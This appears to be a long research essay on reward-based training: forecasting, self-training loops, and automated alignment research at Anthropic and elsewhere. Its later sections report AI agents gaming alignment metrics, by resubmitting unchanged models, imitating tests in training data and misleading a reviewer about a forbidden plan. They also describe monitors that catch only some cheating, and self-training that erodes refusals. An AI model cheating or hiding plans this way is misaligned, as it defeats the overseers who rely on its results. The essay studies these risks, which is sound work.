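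Researchers avoid the wait by using past questions and limiting the model to information published beforehand. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score by 27% this way, and the model then outperformed one seven times its size. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) also let its model search for evidence during training, which used more than 2,100 questions from a prediction market. The model's calibration, or how well its stated probabilities matched how often events happened, improved by 30% to 40%. It scored 0.254 to Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 (lower is better), practically a tie on 265 questions, at about 5% of the cost.

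#### AI against the best human forecasters

AI forecasting improved quickly in 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's benchmark. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, the first time an AI had won (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

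In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the benchmark compares new AI systems with human forecasts collected in a single round in 2024. The objection is reasonable, though the company has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services. Its earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters' Brier score on questions from prediction markets at about 0.039 that spring, against 0.059 for the best AI.

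Dominus (2026) points out another problem with those questions: forecasters could see the market's price. By August, none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price after correction for the number of tests, and neither had the superforecasters. Matching the best humans on these questions may therefore require little more than copying the market well.

According to the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI is at least as good as the best humans at forecasting ordinary questions. Experts interviewed for the post thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy. Conditional questions matter more for judgement, because people usually want a forecast to help them choose between actions.

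The record of the leading systems also isn't a direct test of reward. According to the Hindustan Times, the best ones combine general models from several companies with software that gathers data and has the models debate. Their developers re-run them on past events to improve their instructions and data, so events help shape the systems even if they don't change the models' weights. Lightning Rod (2026) says that its small model performs alongside superforecasters, but the company sells forecasting models. The better evidence is that reward from events can bring a small model level with much larger ones. Nobody has yet shown that it takes a model past the best human forecasters.

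Winning forecasts may also come from something other than better judgement. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that AI judgement is generally worse than people's. It attributes AI's success to speed and breadth, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. The training by Afifi and colleagues also changed how their model did research, reducing its searches per question from 3.8 to 2.25.

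### Is the grader the real limit?

The debate experiment suggests that what reward can teach depends on the model's repertoire as well as the grader. It allows a rough comparison of the two because every run started from the same model. Replacing the judge with correct answers raised the best accuracy by 4.7 points, but the model trained on correct answers still failed on 22.7% of the problems, so better grading would have fixed only a small part of the errors. The grader mattered more as training continued, since accuracy under the judge alone kept falling after its peak.

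How much the grader limits the model's judgement depends on whether reward sharpens or expands what the model can already do. Suppose reward only sharpens, and the model already has two habits, answering with what is most likely true and answering with what its supervisors would say. Both earn the same reward when the supervisors are right, but the second earns more when they are predictably wrong. Developers can reduce that advantage by leaving out doubtful questions, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues do. If the two habits then earn equal rewards, in Geodesic's toy model whichever is more common at the start grows. A mediocre grader may therefore be good enough if the truthful habit is the more common one. If the model has no better judgement to bring out, its repertoire is the main limit, because even a perfect grader can't supply what is missing.

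Under expansion, reward can build judgement the model didn't have, but it can equally build new ways to fool the grader. The grader has to tell these apart in answers unlike any it has seen, and this gets harder as the model improves. So the claim that the grader is the real limit is much stronger under expansion. Developers could partly avoid this limit by rewarding only judgements they can check and relying on transfer to harder ones, as in the experiments with string functions. But judgement about long-term risks may need something that no checkable question requires.

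### Telling created judgement from elicited judgement

The forecasting studies can't show whether reward created any judgement, because the models could have learned it from pretraining text, which is full of forecasts and the history behind them. Pass@k doesn't help either, because random guessing on a yes-or-no question is right at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time.

A better test would sample whole methods of judging. Researchers could have the base model write 1,000 different procedures for judging and apply each to the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would get 80 or more right about once in 1.8 billion attempts. If one of the procedures got at least 80 right on these questions and on 100 new ones, the judgement was already in the model's repertoire.

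The questions should concern an invented world, such as a simulated economy with hidden rules, so no pretraining text describes it. The supervisors would see only part of the data and make systematic mistakes. Researchers would train one copy of the model on what happens in the simulation and another on agreement with the supervisors. A third would get outcomes shuffled between questions, so its rewards contained no information about the rules. A fourth would train on its own consistent labels.

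All the copies would then be tested in a second world with different rules and a short time to observe it, so a copy that had only memorised the first world's rules would gain nothing. Suppose the copy trained on real outcomes beat the supervisors there. If the shuffled copy, the self-labelled copy or one of the base model's own procedures also beat them, reward had probably elicited judgement that was already present. If none of these did, that would be good evidence that reward had created the judgement.

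The base model might still have the ability in a form that none of these methods reveals. To estimate that risk, researchers could train another copy to judge such worlds well, then train it to use the skill only when the prompt contains a password. If sampling procedures and training on consistent labels can't recover the skill from that copy without the password, their failure on the base model is very weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

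## Whether repeated rounds of self-training add up

Bootstrapping means using a model's own outputs or judgements to train its next version. It repeats the sampling, grading and training of ordinary reinforcement learning but moves on to harder tasks as the model improves. In some versions, the model also writes the tasks or grades its own answers. If the gains from successive rounds add up, a model could end up far beyond its starting point even if no single round teaches it much.

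Repeated self-training is older than today's language models. In 2017, Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber trained a program to play the board game Hex with a method called expert iteration. A slow search, guided by a neural network, found better moves than the network chose by itself. The network learned to imitate those moves, which made the next search stronger. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and his colleagues applied a similar loop to language models in a method called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). Their model wrote out its reasoning, and they fine-tuned it on the reasoning that had led to correct answers. When it got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there.

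### How sharpening the parts can expand the whole

Suppose a task takes eight steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3. It completes the whole task with probability 0.3⁸, or about 7 times in 100,000. Only about one in 1,900 groups of eight attempts would contain a success, so GRPO would hardly ever have anything to reinforce. But if practice on easier tasks raises the probability of getting each step right to 0.9, the model completes the whole task with probability 0.9⁸, or 43% of the time.

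This practice only sharpens the steps, because the model could already do each of them in three attempts out of ten. But the whole task was outside its repertoire with 1,000 attempts, since it had only about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once in that many. Sharpening the steps has therefore expanded the set of whole tasks the model can do.

Easier tasks make this possible because the model earns reward on them along the way. Each row of the table assumes that practice has raised the reliability of every step to the value shown.

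| Reliability of each step | Length of practice task | At least one success in 8 attempts at it | Success on the eight-step task, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 steps | 53% | 0.007% |
| 0.5 | 4 steps | 40% | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 8 steps | 38% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 8 steps | 99% | 43% |

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that a model that can do each step can also do them in sequence. Qu's digit-string models could not, even though they performed each operation almost perfectly. Suppose that the eight-step task also requires seven switches from one step to the next, and that the model makes each switch with probability 0.3. Raising every step to 0.9 then gives 0.9⁸ × 0.3⁷, or about 9 successes in 100,000, which is hardly better than before. The practice tasks therefore have to include short combinations. (A model that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better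 than these formulas suggest.)

The example also assumes that the grader is accurate. If a wrong method passes the easy tests, practice teaches the model to use it consistently, and the model then uses it in every longer task.

### When a step is missing

If a model gets each of seven steps right 90% of the time but the eighth only once in a million tries, it completes the task about once in two million attempts. Further practice on the other seven steps can at most about double that rate.

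*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* tests several remedies on a graph-search task that the base model never solves. Rewards for partial progress, finer credit assignment and incentives for variety all failed. Adding easy versions of the task worked, but only because the model sometimes solved them.

Practice on other problems can help a model solve ones it previously failed, but only to a limited extent. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) follows 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed to solve in 64 attempts each. During GRPO training, the average chance of solving one within eight attempts rose to about 24% after 300 to 400 steps and then levelled off. After 1,200 steps, the model still failed every attempt at more than three-quarters of them.

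Developers who know the right answers can use them as hints, much as in STaR. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, showed a copy of the model the correct answer, kept the reasoning that reached it, and used that copy as a teacher for the model without the hint. They derive a lower limit on the accuracy after each round:

next accuracy ≥ current accuracy + teacher's lead − loss from imperfect imitation.

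The inequality guarantees progress only while the hint gives the teacher a lead larger than the loss. As the model improves, the hint helps less, and training levels off. On undergraduate chemistry questions, the method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41.5% to 82.9% in ten hours, compared with 73.9% for GRPO. But the model reached 81.4% when the teacher saw only the model's own successful answers, so hints added little there. Hints mattered more early in biology training. After an hour, the model trained with hints had gone from 30.5% to 55.1%, while GRPO had made no progress. Someone had to supply the correct answers in every case.

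### When the model writes its own tasks

Many rounds of self-training require many new tasks, which the model could write itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which a proposer writes problems and a solver attempts them. The proposer and solver can be the same model with different prompts. Such systems grade answers in different ways. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), Absolute Zero runs code, Agent0 takes the majority vote of the model's own answers, and SPICE draws questions and reference answers from documents.

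The new tasks must also be the right difficulty. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a loop of 15 rounds in which the solver makes eight attempts at each proposed problem. The researchers drop problems that it solves every time or never. This avoids groups with equal scores, but it also removes many of the problems that could teach the model most. A problem that the solver solves once in 100 attempts on average has a 92% chance of being dropped.

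Variety is harder to maintain than difficulty. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) explains that a proposer tends to write clean, familiar tasks because it samples from what it already considers likely. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that task variety stopped growing early in training, around when solvers in earlier work had stopped improving. The researchers suspect that games like Go avoid this because their rules define legal moves and winning, while nothing comparable checks a question written in ordinary language.

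Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, measured how a self-training loop runs out of new tasks. Their proposer, a version of Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote short Python programs, and the solver predicted what they would print. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it relied on old tasks, and stopped learning after about 440 steps. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs qualified as new training tasks. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside, though the loop would then no longer supply everything it needs.

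### How a loop confirms its own mistakes

A model that grades its answers by how often they agree can reinforce an error. Suppose it answers a question 16 times. Ten answers agree on the same wrong result, four are right, and the other two differ from everything else. If the reward is the share of answers that agree, the wrong result earns 10/16, or 0.625, and the right one earns 0.25. The mean reward is about 0.46, so training makes the wrong result more likely and the right one less likely. Once all 16 answers agree, every reward is 1 and the update is zero, so training does not correct the mistake.

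If the right answer is the most common one, the same arithmetic favours it. But unless learning on some questions transfers to others, this kind of grading can't raise accuracy above the share of questions on which the right answer was already the most common.

Pu and colleagues tested agreement against a reward based on the programs' real output. They also varied whether a filter removed programs that crashed or printed different things when run twice. A second version of the experiment replaced Python with a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one answer. The model's accuracy before training was about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language. These are the final accuracies when the proposer's own reward used the real output:

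| Solver's reward | Python, with filter | Python, no filter | Artificial language, with filter | Artificial language, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the real output | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
| Agrees with the model's other answers | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |

Without the filter, training in Python destroyed the model's ability even when the solver's reward used the real output. The proposer got more reward when the solver failed, and it began writing programs whose output varied from run to run, which no solver can learn to predict. In the artificial language, which rules out such programs, only the solver trained on agreement fell far below its starting point.

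Pu and colleagues conclude that controlling which tasks enter training matters more than the choice of reward. Their experiments support this for programs, but their task filter runs every program, so even the loop that rewarded agreement depended on an outside check. A loop that trains a model to judge research proposals would have no such filter.

A filter that lets through a small share of bad programs can do damage that is hard to notice. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the bad programs, the gap between the solver's agreement and its real accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while its accuracy on separate test programs hardly changed. When they let through 40%, accuracy on the test programs fell to 0.4%, but an average over a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting value. Developers who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

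#### Confidence as a reward

Agreement is difficult to measure for code, because two correct programs can look quite different. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, therefore tested rewards based on the model's confidence. One of them is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer y to a question x:

reward = (1/T) · log π(y | x),

where T is the number of tokens and π is the model. The other three measure in different ways how strongly the model prefers some tokens to others. None of them depends on whether the program works.

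Jin and colleagues used four different rewards to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. With one of the rewards, accuracy on new programming problems reached 16.6% after 30 steps, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps of GRPO with real tests. All four runs then levelled off or got worse, and the worst fell to 9.3% by step 200. After 100 steps, the average answer had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer, because the model was more confident in short answers. In some other runs, answers grew until they hit the length limit. Confidence rose for both right and wrong programs, so it became a worse guide to correctness.

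If the starting model is weak, its confidence can be misleading from the outset. *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) describes a robot-control model, trained on a single demonstration, whose confidence reward was highest for a movement that stopped short of the goal.

### What a collapsed model can still learn

Jin and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training could repair the damage. They took models from two points in the confidence training and gave each 40 more steps of GRPO with real tests. GRPO starting from the original model reached 15.4%.

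| Confidence reward used first | Best accuracy after resuming from step 50 | Best accuracy after resuming from step 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Probability disparity | 14.6% | 14.2% |
| Token entropy | 15.1% | 14.8% |
| Trajectory entropy | 14.3% | 13.9% |

The paper's main text concludes that GRPO can't recover the performance of models from late in the confidence training. The results in its appendix are more mixed. Two of the four late models ended within half a point of their earlier counterparts, and accuracy was still rising in both. The self-certainty model stayed well behind, and the trajectory-entropy model fell back to 12.9% by the end. The test has only 279 problems, so one point is about three problems. Collapse is clearly a risk, but 40 steps are too few to show that it is permanent. None of the models did better than one trained with real tests from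 the beginning, so the confidence training gave no lasting benefit.

A model that scores higher after one stage of training isn't necessarily a better starting point for the next. *Solvent* (2026) describes training a model to plan the synthesis of molecules. Fine-tuning three times on the same examples instead of once raised the model's success rate from 26.4% to 32.9% on a single attempt, and from 69.6% to 75.3% within eight attempts. But the model fine-tuned three times levelled off earlier in the reinforcement learning that followed. The researchers think the extra fine-tuning reduced exploration, and they used the model that had seen the examples once. Always keeping the highest-scoring model could therefore slow progress in later rounds.

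### Agents that prepare another model

AI agents can now do some of this preparation themselves. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sets agents six tasks in AI development. In one, an agent has 12 hours and four graphics processors to midtrain Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model, on supplied datasets or the model's own outputs. Each model then goes through the same five hours of GRPO on mathematics, coding and science. The agent does not see the questions used in that stage or the final tests.

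| Preparation before the same reinforcement learning | Average test score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| Equal shares of all 15 datasets | 11.7% |
| Published human recipe | 17.5% |
| Chosen by GPT-6.1 Sol | 17.8% |
| Chosen by Claude Opus 5 | 20.1% |
| Chosen by Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.9% |

Zhou and colleagues find that the model an agent submits largely determines its final score, because the reinforcement learning stage mostly teaches the format of the answers. Opus 5.5 trained its model on complete reasoning with verified answers, written in the formats the tests would require. It also chose settings that helped the model finish within the length limit. Four of the 11 agents did worse than they would have with no preparation. Some of their models had learned to start long chains of reasoning but not to finish them.

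This fits the selection view, but reward had little opportunity to build new abilities in this test because the model is tiny, the reinforcement learning is short and gentle, and every model scored at or below chance on the science questions. Another task in the benchmark allows only reinforcement learning and uses a model with 30 billion parameters. Opus 5.5 raised that model's share of programming problems solved from 38.4% to 53.3%, almost matching the 53.9% from a human-built system. Reward made a large difference here, although the scores don't show whether it expanded the model's repertoire.

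Opus 5.5 matched or beat the human-built system on all six tasks, but it did not train its own successor. Zhou and colleagues say that real self-improvement would require much larger tasks and budgets. For repeated rounds to add up, each round would have to produce a model that is better at preparing the next, and the benchmark doesn't test this.

### Whether good behaviour survives the rounds

A loop that trains a skill tests that skill in every round. If a model being trained to program gets worse at programming, it gets less reward, and training corrects the decline. Honesty and caution have no similar protection unless the grader measures them.

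Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, show that repeated self-training can make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They used 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused. They added a harmless remark such as "Excellent" to each request, recorded the model's response, and trained the model to respond in the same way without the remark. The updated model then produced the next response. On a separate set of harmful requests, the share that Qwen3-14B complied with rose from 31% to 97%. For Phi-4, a model of the same size, it rose from 26% to 94%. Both models kept their ability to do mathematics and follow instructions.

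The training data began as refusals, so the model hadn't copied harmful answers from anyone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the remark slightly changed the first few words of each response, and that repetition amplified the change. Feedback from a simulated user who praised the refusals also raised compliance, to as much as 64%, but a remark telling the model not to help did not. Among the Qwen3 models they tested, the effect was stronger in larger ones.

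The experiment differs considerably from ordinary bootstrapping. It used no reward, and training on harmless requests caused the problem only when the requests were selected for that purpose, not when they were chosen at random. The researchers also report the stage of training at which compliance was highest. They leave open whether a loop that improves a useful skill would have the same effect.

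*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) offers some evidence that self-training can make a model less safe. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with Absolute Zero's self-play. It gave safe responses in 63.5% of their tests after reinforcement learning and in 52.25% after a version that used supervised training instead. They found no sign that bad examples in the data caused the drop in safety.

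Even if a disposition doesn't decline on average, it may drift, as admissions of failure did from run to run in Feng and colleagues' experiments. When self-training is repeated, each round starts from one run of the previous round, so these differences can accumulate. Drift towards dishonesty may also be hard to reverse, because reward can't reinforce honest admissions if the model stops producing them. A skill can disappear in the same way, but the loss would show up in its test score.

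A model's own account of its progress or values is a poor safeguard. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes models that repeatedly changed themselves in ways they judged to be improvements. At 20 points over 101 rounds, a blind judge compared GPT-4o's changes with the versions they replaced and never found a difference. It judged GPT-5.1's changes worse more often than better. The models described their core values in stable terms throughout, but the researchers caution that this doesn't show the models' behaviour was stable.

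Developers could instead measure behaviour after every round. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes automatic checks for drift, with thresholds set in advance, and a training penalty for breaking safety constraints. Such checks need to compare each version with the original model as well as the previous one. If every round removed 2% of the remaining honest behaviour, each comparison with the previous version would look harmless, but after 50 rounds only 36% of the original honest behaviour would be left.

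## What follows for automated alignment research

Some AI developers hope to have AI systems do alignment research, with each generation of models helping to align the next. The main reason, according to *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, is that the problem may need a lot of work quickly, and human researchers are slow and few. The goal described in the talk is an "alignment MVP", Jan Leike of Anthropic's term for an AI system that does this research at least as well as the best human experts.

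*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical plan for automating alignment research. Developers build agents that can run alignment experiments, and they check that these agents aren't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. People and agents then gather evidence on whether the next, more capable model is scheming. If the evidence is reassuring enough, developers deploy that model, and it joins the research on its successor. People hand over more of the work as the agents improve.

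If reward mostly sharpens what models can already do, training should produce agents that competently recombine known methods wherever a score indicates what works. If reward expands what models can do, agents may also have new ideas, including wrong arguments that persuade reviewers. If whether it sharpens or expands depends on which component skills a model has, the same agent could be ready for one kind of alignment work and useless for another.

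### Ten failures and a scoreboard

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried the plan at Anthropic on problems that already have good tests. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that propose, run and evaluate alignment experiments. The agents attempted to fix ten failures, one at a time, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

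For each failure, four other agents first compiled a survey of published methods. Five researcher agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing how well it worked. A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it. The agent saw the scores but none of the test questions.

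Each failure had three to five tests. On each test, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

(result after training − result before) / (1 − result before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. With three tests, this is the cube root of the shares' product, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. A method was also disqualified if the trained model did clearly worse on tests of knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

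| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States under pressure what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group determine what it writes | 60% |
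| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The low figure for sycophancy combines uneven results from three tests. The best method closed 68% of the gap on one and 33% on another, which implies only about 8% on the third.

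Chen and colleagues withheld an additional test for each failure from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this test for all ten failures. The methods the researchers chose for further study also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations meant to provoke another into misbehaving. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

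These results depended on having several tests. When the agents had only one test for prompt injection, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two tests they hadn't seen, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

Even with several tests, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. Petri rated the untrained model's deception at 7.5 out of 10, where higher is worse. A mid-ranked method got 5.4 and the winning method got 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so this may not hold generally.

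#### What changed after August

This work first appeared in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", fits the experiment better because the researchers deliberately chose failures that people already know how to measure.

They also added "largely" to the claim that the methods preserved general capability. The weaker claim is right, because scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because it has so few test questions that it detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic still writes in a shorter summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, that the fixes did not degrade capabilities.

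Another sentence originally said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. It now refers to tests specified in advance. People choose those tests, so their judgement still matters.

### Why the human comparison is not like for like

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose training methods. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures, and the research team implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

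But the people never saw a score or had a chance to revise their ideas, while the agents scored roughly 150 methods for each failure. The later version of the paper therefore calls the human methods "one-shot". Picking the best of many noisy results also exaggerates how good the winner is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer would still look about 8 points better than it was.

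The comparison is most striking for deception, where Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But the agents' figure averages the best methods from several searches, while the human figure averages all the proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat these results as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

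They also started 30 searches from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were about the same. This suggests that the agents didn't need a person to choose their starting point, but it doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because both groups of agents had read the human-written literature.

### Mostly familiar methods

As the sharpening view would predict, the agents mostly refined methods people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

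The agents' ideas sometimes differed little from people's. For reducing deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gave without pressure. The agent's method made a sensible refinement by adding pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model therefore had to learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

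The agents could produce less conventional ideas when required to. In two extra searches, a proposal could go ahead only if another model judged it surprising enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. Human ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively. Opus 4.8 had no extra training for this, so it could already produce these ideas. In the Petri audits, the more novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The novelty ratings came from AI models, which may not recognise a new idea as well as an expert would.

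The results also depended on what the target models could already do. About three-quarters of the methods used the target model's own outputs as training data. Chen and colleagues also excluded tests on which a model initially scored below 5%, because it might have lacked the necessary ability. The agents therefore mostly had to make good behaviour more frequent, and their results provide little evidence about failures where a model never behaves well.

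### Sonnet 5 trains an early Opus 4.8

In the main experiment, a strong model fixed much weaker ones. The plan for automated alignment requires weaker models to fix stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some training on alignment-relevant data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable, scoring 156 on a general capabilities index compared with 158 for the early Opus.

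Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score across all ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

This is impressive, but the 65% is a score on the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do better on. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with much more than these ten failures. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which the effects of OpenAI's alignment documents mostly faded.

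The researchers rejected solutions that made the model refuse more harmless requests. Without this rule, the agents in a similar search on a 32-billion-parameter model would have won by making the model less helpful. Their highest-scoring attempt got 48.0, more than twice the 21.6 of the best accepted one, but it also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

### How the agents cheated

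After each search, a monitor looked for cheating in the agents' work, including their written reasoning. It found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. Ten involved training data designed to imitate a test, and eight were attempts to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan; some cases fell into more than one category. Only one cheat ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

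The true number could be higher, since these are only the cases the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal cheating in its reasoning, but a future model might not.

People can miss cheating as well. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a project by the organisation Arcadia Impact in which a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric. In another Arcadia Impact project, the metric reached its maximum almost immediately, so it could no longer guide the search.

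### The earlier weak-to-strong experiment

Anthropic had previously given agents the problem that Burns and colleagues studied, which is how to train a strong model using a weaker model's labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The strong model had to learn which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours. This cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*.

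The best method also worked on separate mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they had not extracted the model's preferences well enough for the method to use. Still, a method can do extremely well on the problem where agents found it but help little elsewhere.

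The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, they found that the most common answer to a question was often right. In programming, they identified which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually wrong. Neither shortcut requires learning from a weak supervisor, so the researchers ran the main search only on the chat data, where shortcuts were harder to find.

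Giving each agent a different research direction led to faster progress and a better final result in this experiment. Without assigned directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues later found no such benefit on jailbreaks when they gave five agents five different human ideas. Their agents started with more varied methods, but the extra variety was gone after about 20 proposals.

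### Searching is not the same as training

Neither experiment used reward to train the agents to do alignment research, and only the target models' weights changed. In the later experiment, Claude kept notes between rounds and read a leaderboard, so it could build on what had worked. The results show what Claude could already do with a scoreboard and many attempts. They don't show how much of this ability came from pretraining and how much from earlier reinforcement learning, or whether further reinforcement learning would extend it.

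Developers could now train the agents directly, using the same scores as a reward. The earlier studies of research ability suggest that this might improve the agents' average proposal but not their best one. It could also make cheating more common. At the measured rate of 2.4%, about 18% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one cheat. Training would reinforce any cheat that raised the score and escaped the monitor, even if the training only sharpened existing abilities.

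### Three kinds of alignment work

Everything the agents achieved depended on people first deciding what to measure. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, separates three kinds of work that people often discuss together. Empirical research designs and runs experiments towards a given aim. Conceptual research works out what the aim should be, how to reach it and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

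Chen and colleagues' agents automated much of the empirical work, but people did the conceptual work of choosing the failures and the tests. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was closer to direct alignment work, and Sonnet 5, like those agents, had a score to guide it.

What models can already do seems largely enough for empirical alignment research when tests are quick and accurate. Cotton-Barratt expects this research to be automated anyway, because automating it requires nearly the same skills as automating research on AI capabilities. He therefore thinks speeding up this automation is less urgent than deciding what the agents should measure.

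Slow experiments could still be a problem. The agents could try over a hundred methods because each took only about half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to test. More reliable agents would waste fewer of these slow attempts, so training with reward would help even if it only sharpened what the agents can already do.

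### Research that nobody can score

Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is often no reliable way to tell whether it has succeeded. That also makes it hard to measure whether a model's existing repertoire is enough.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could make automated alignment research dangerously misleading even if no agent is scheming. They focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. One such task is predicting from a laboratory test how a powerful model will behave in situations where nobody can safely test it.

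Another is combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies all find it safe. Each study would always clear a safe model, but would also clear a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.02%. But suppose they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten would clear a scheming model if it is. Then the chance that the model is scheming is about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher. Even if a thousand more studies with the same assumption also found the model safe, the chance would only fall to about 2.4%.

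Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research makes such shared mistakes more likely because copies of one model have the same weights and training. Automated research also produces more work than people can review carefully, with mistakes unlike those human reviewers are used to, and it may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

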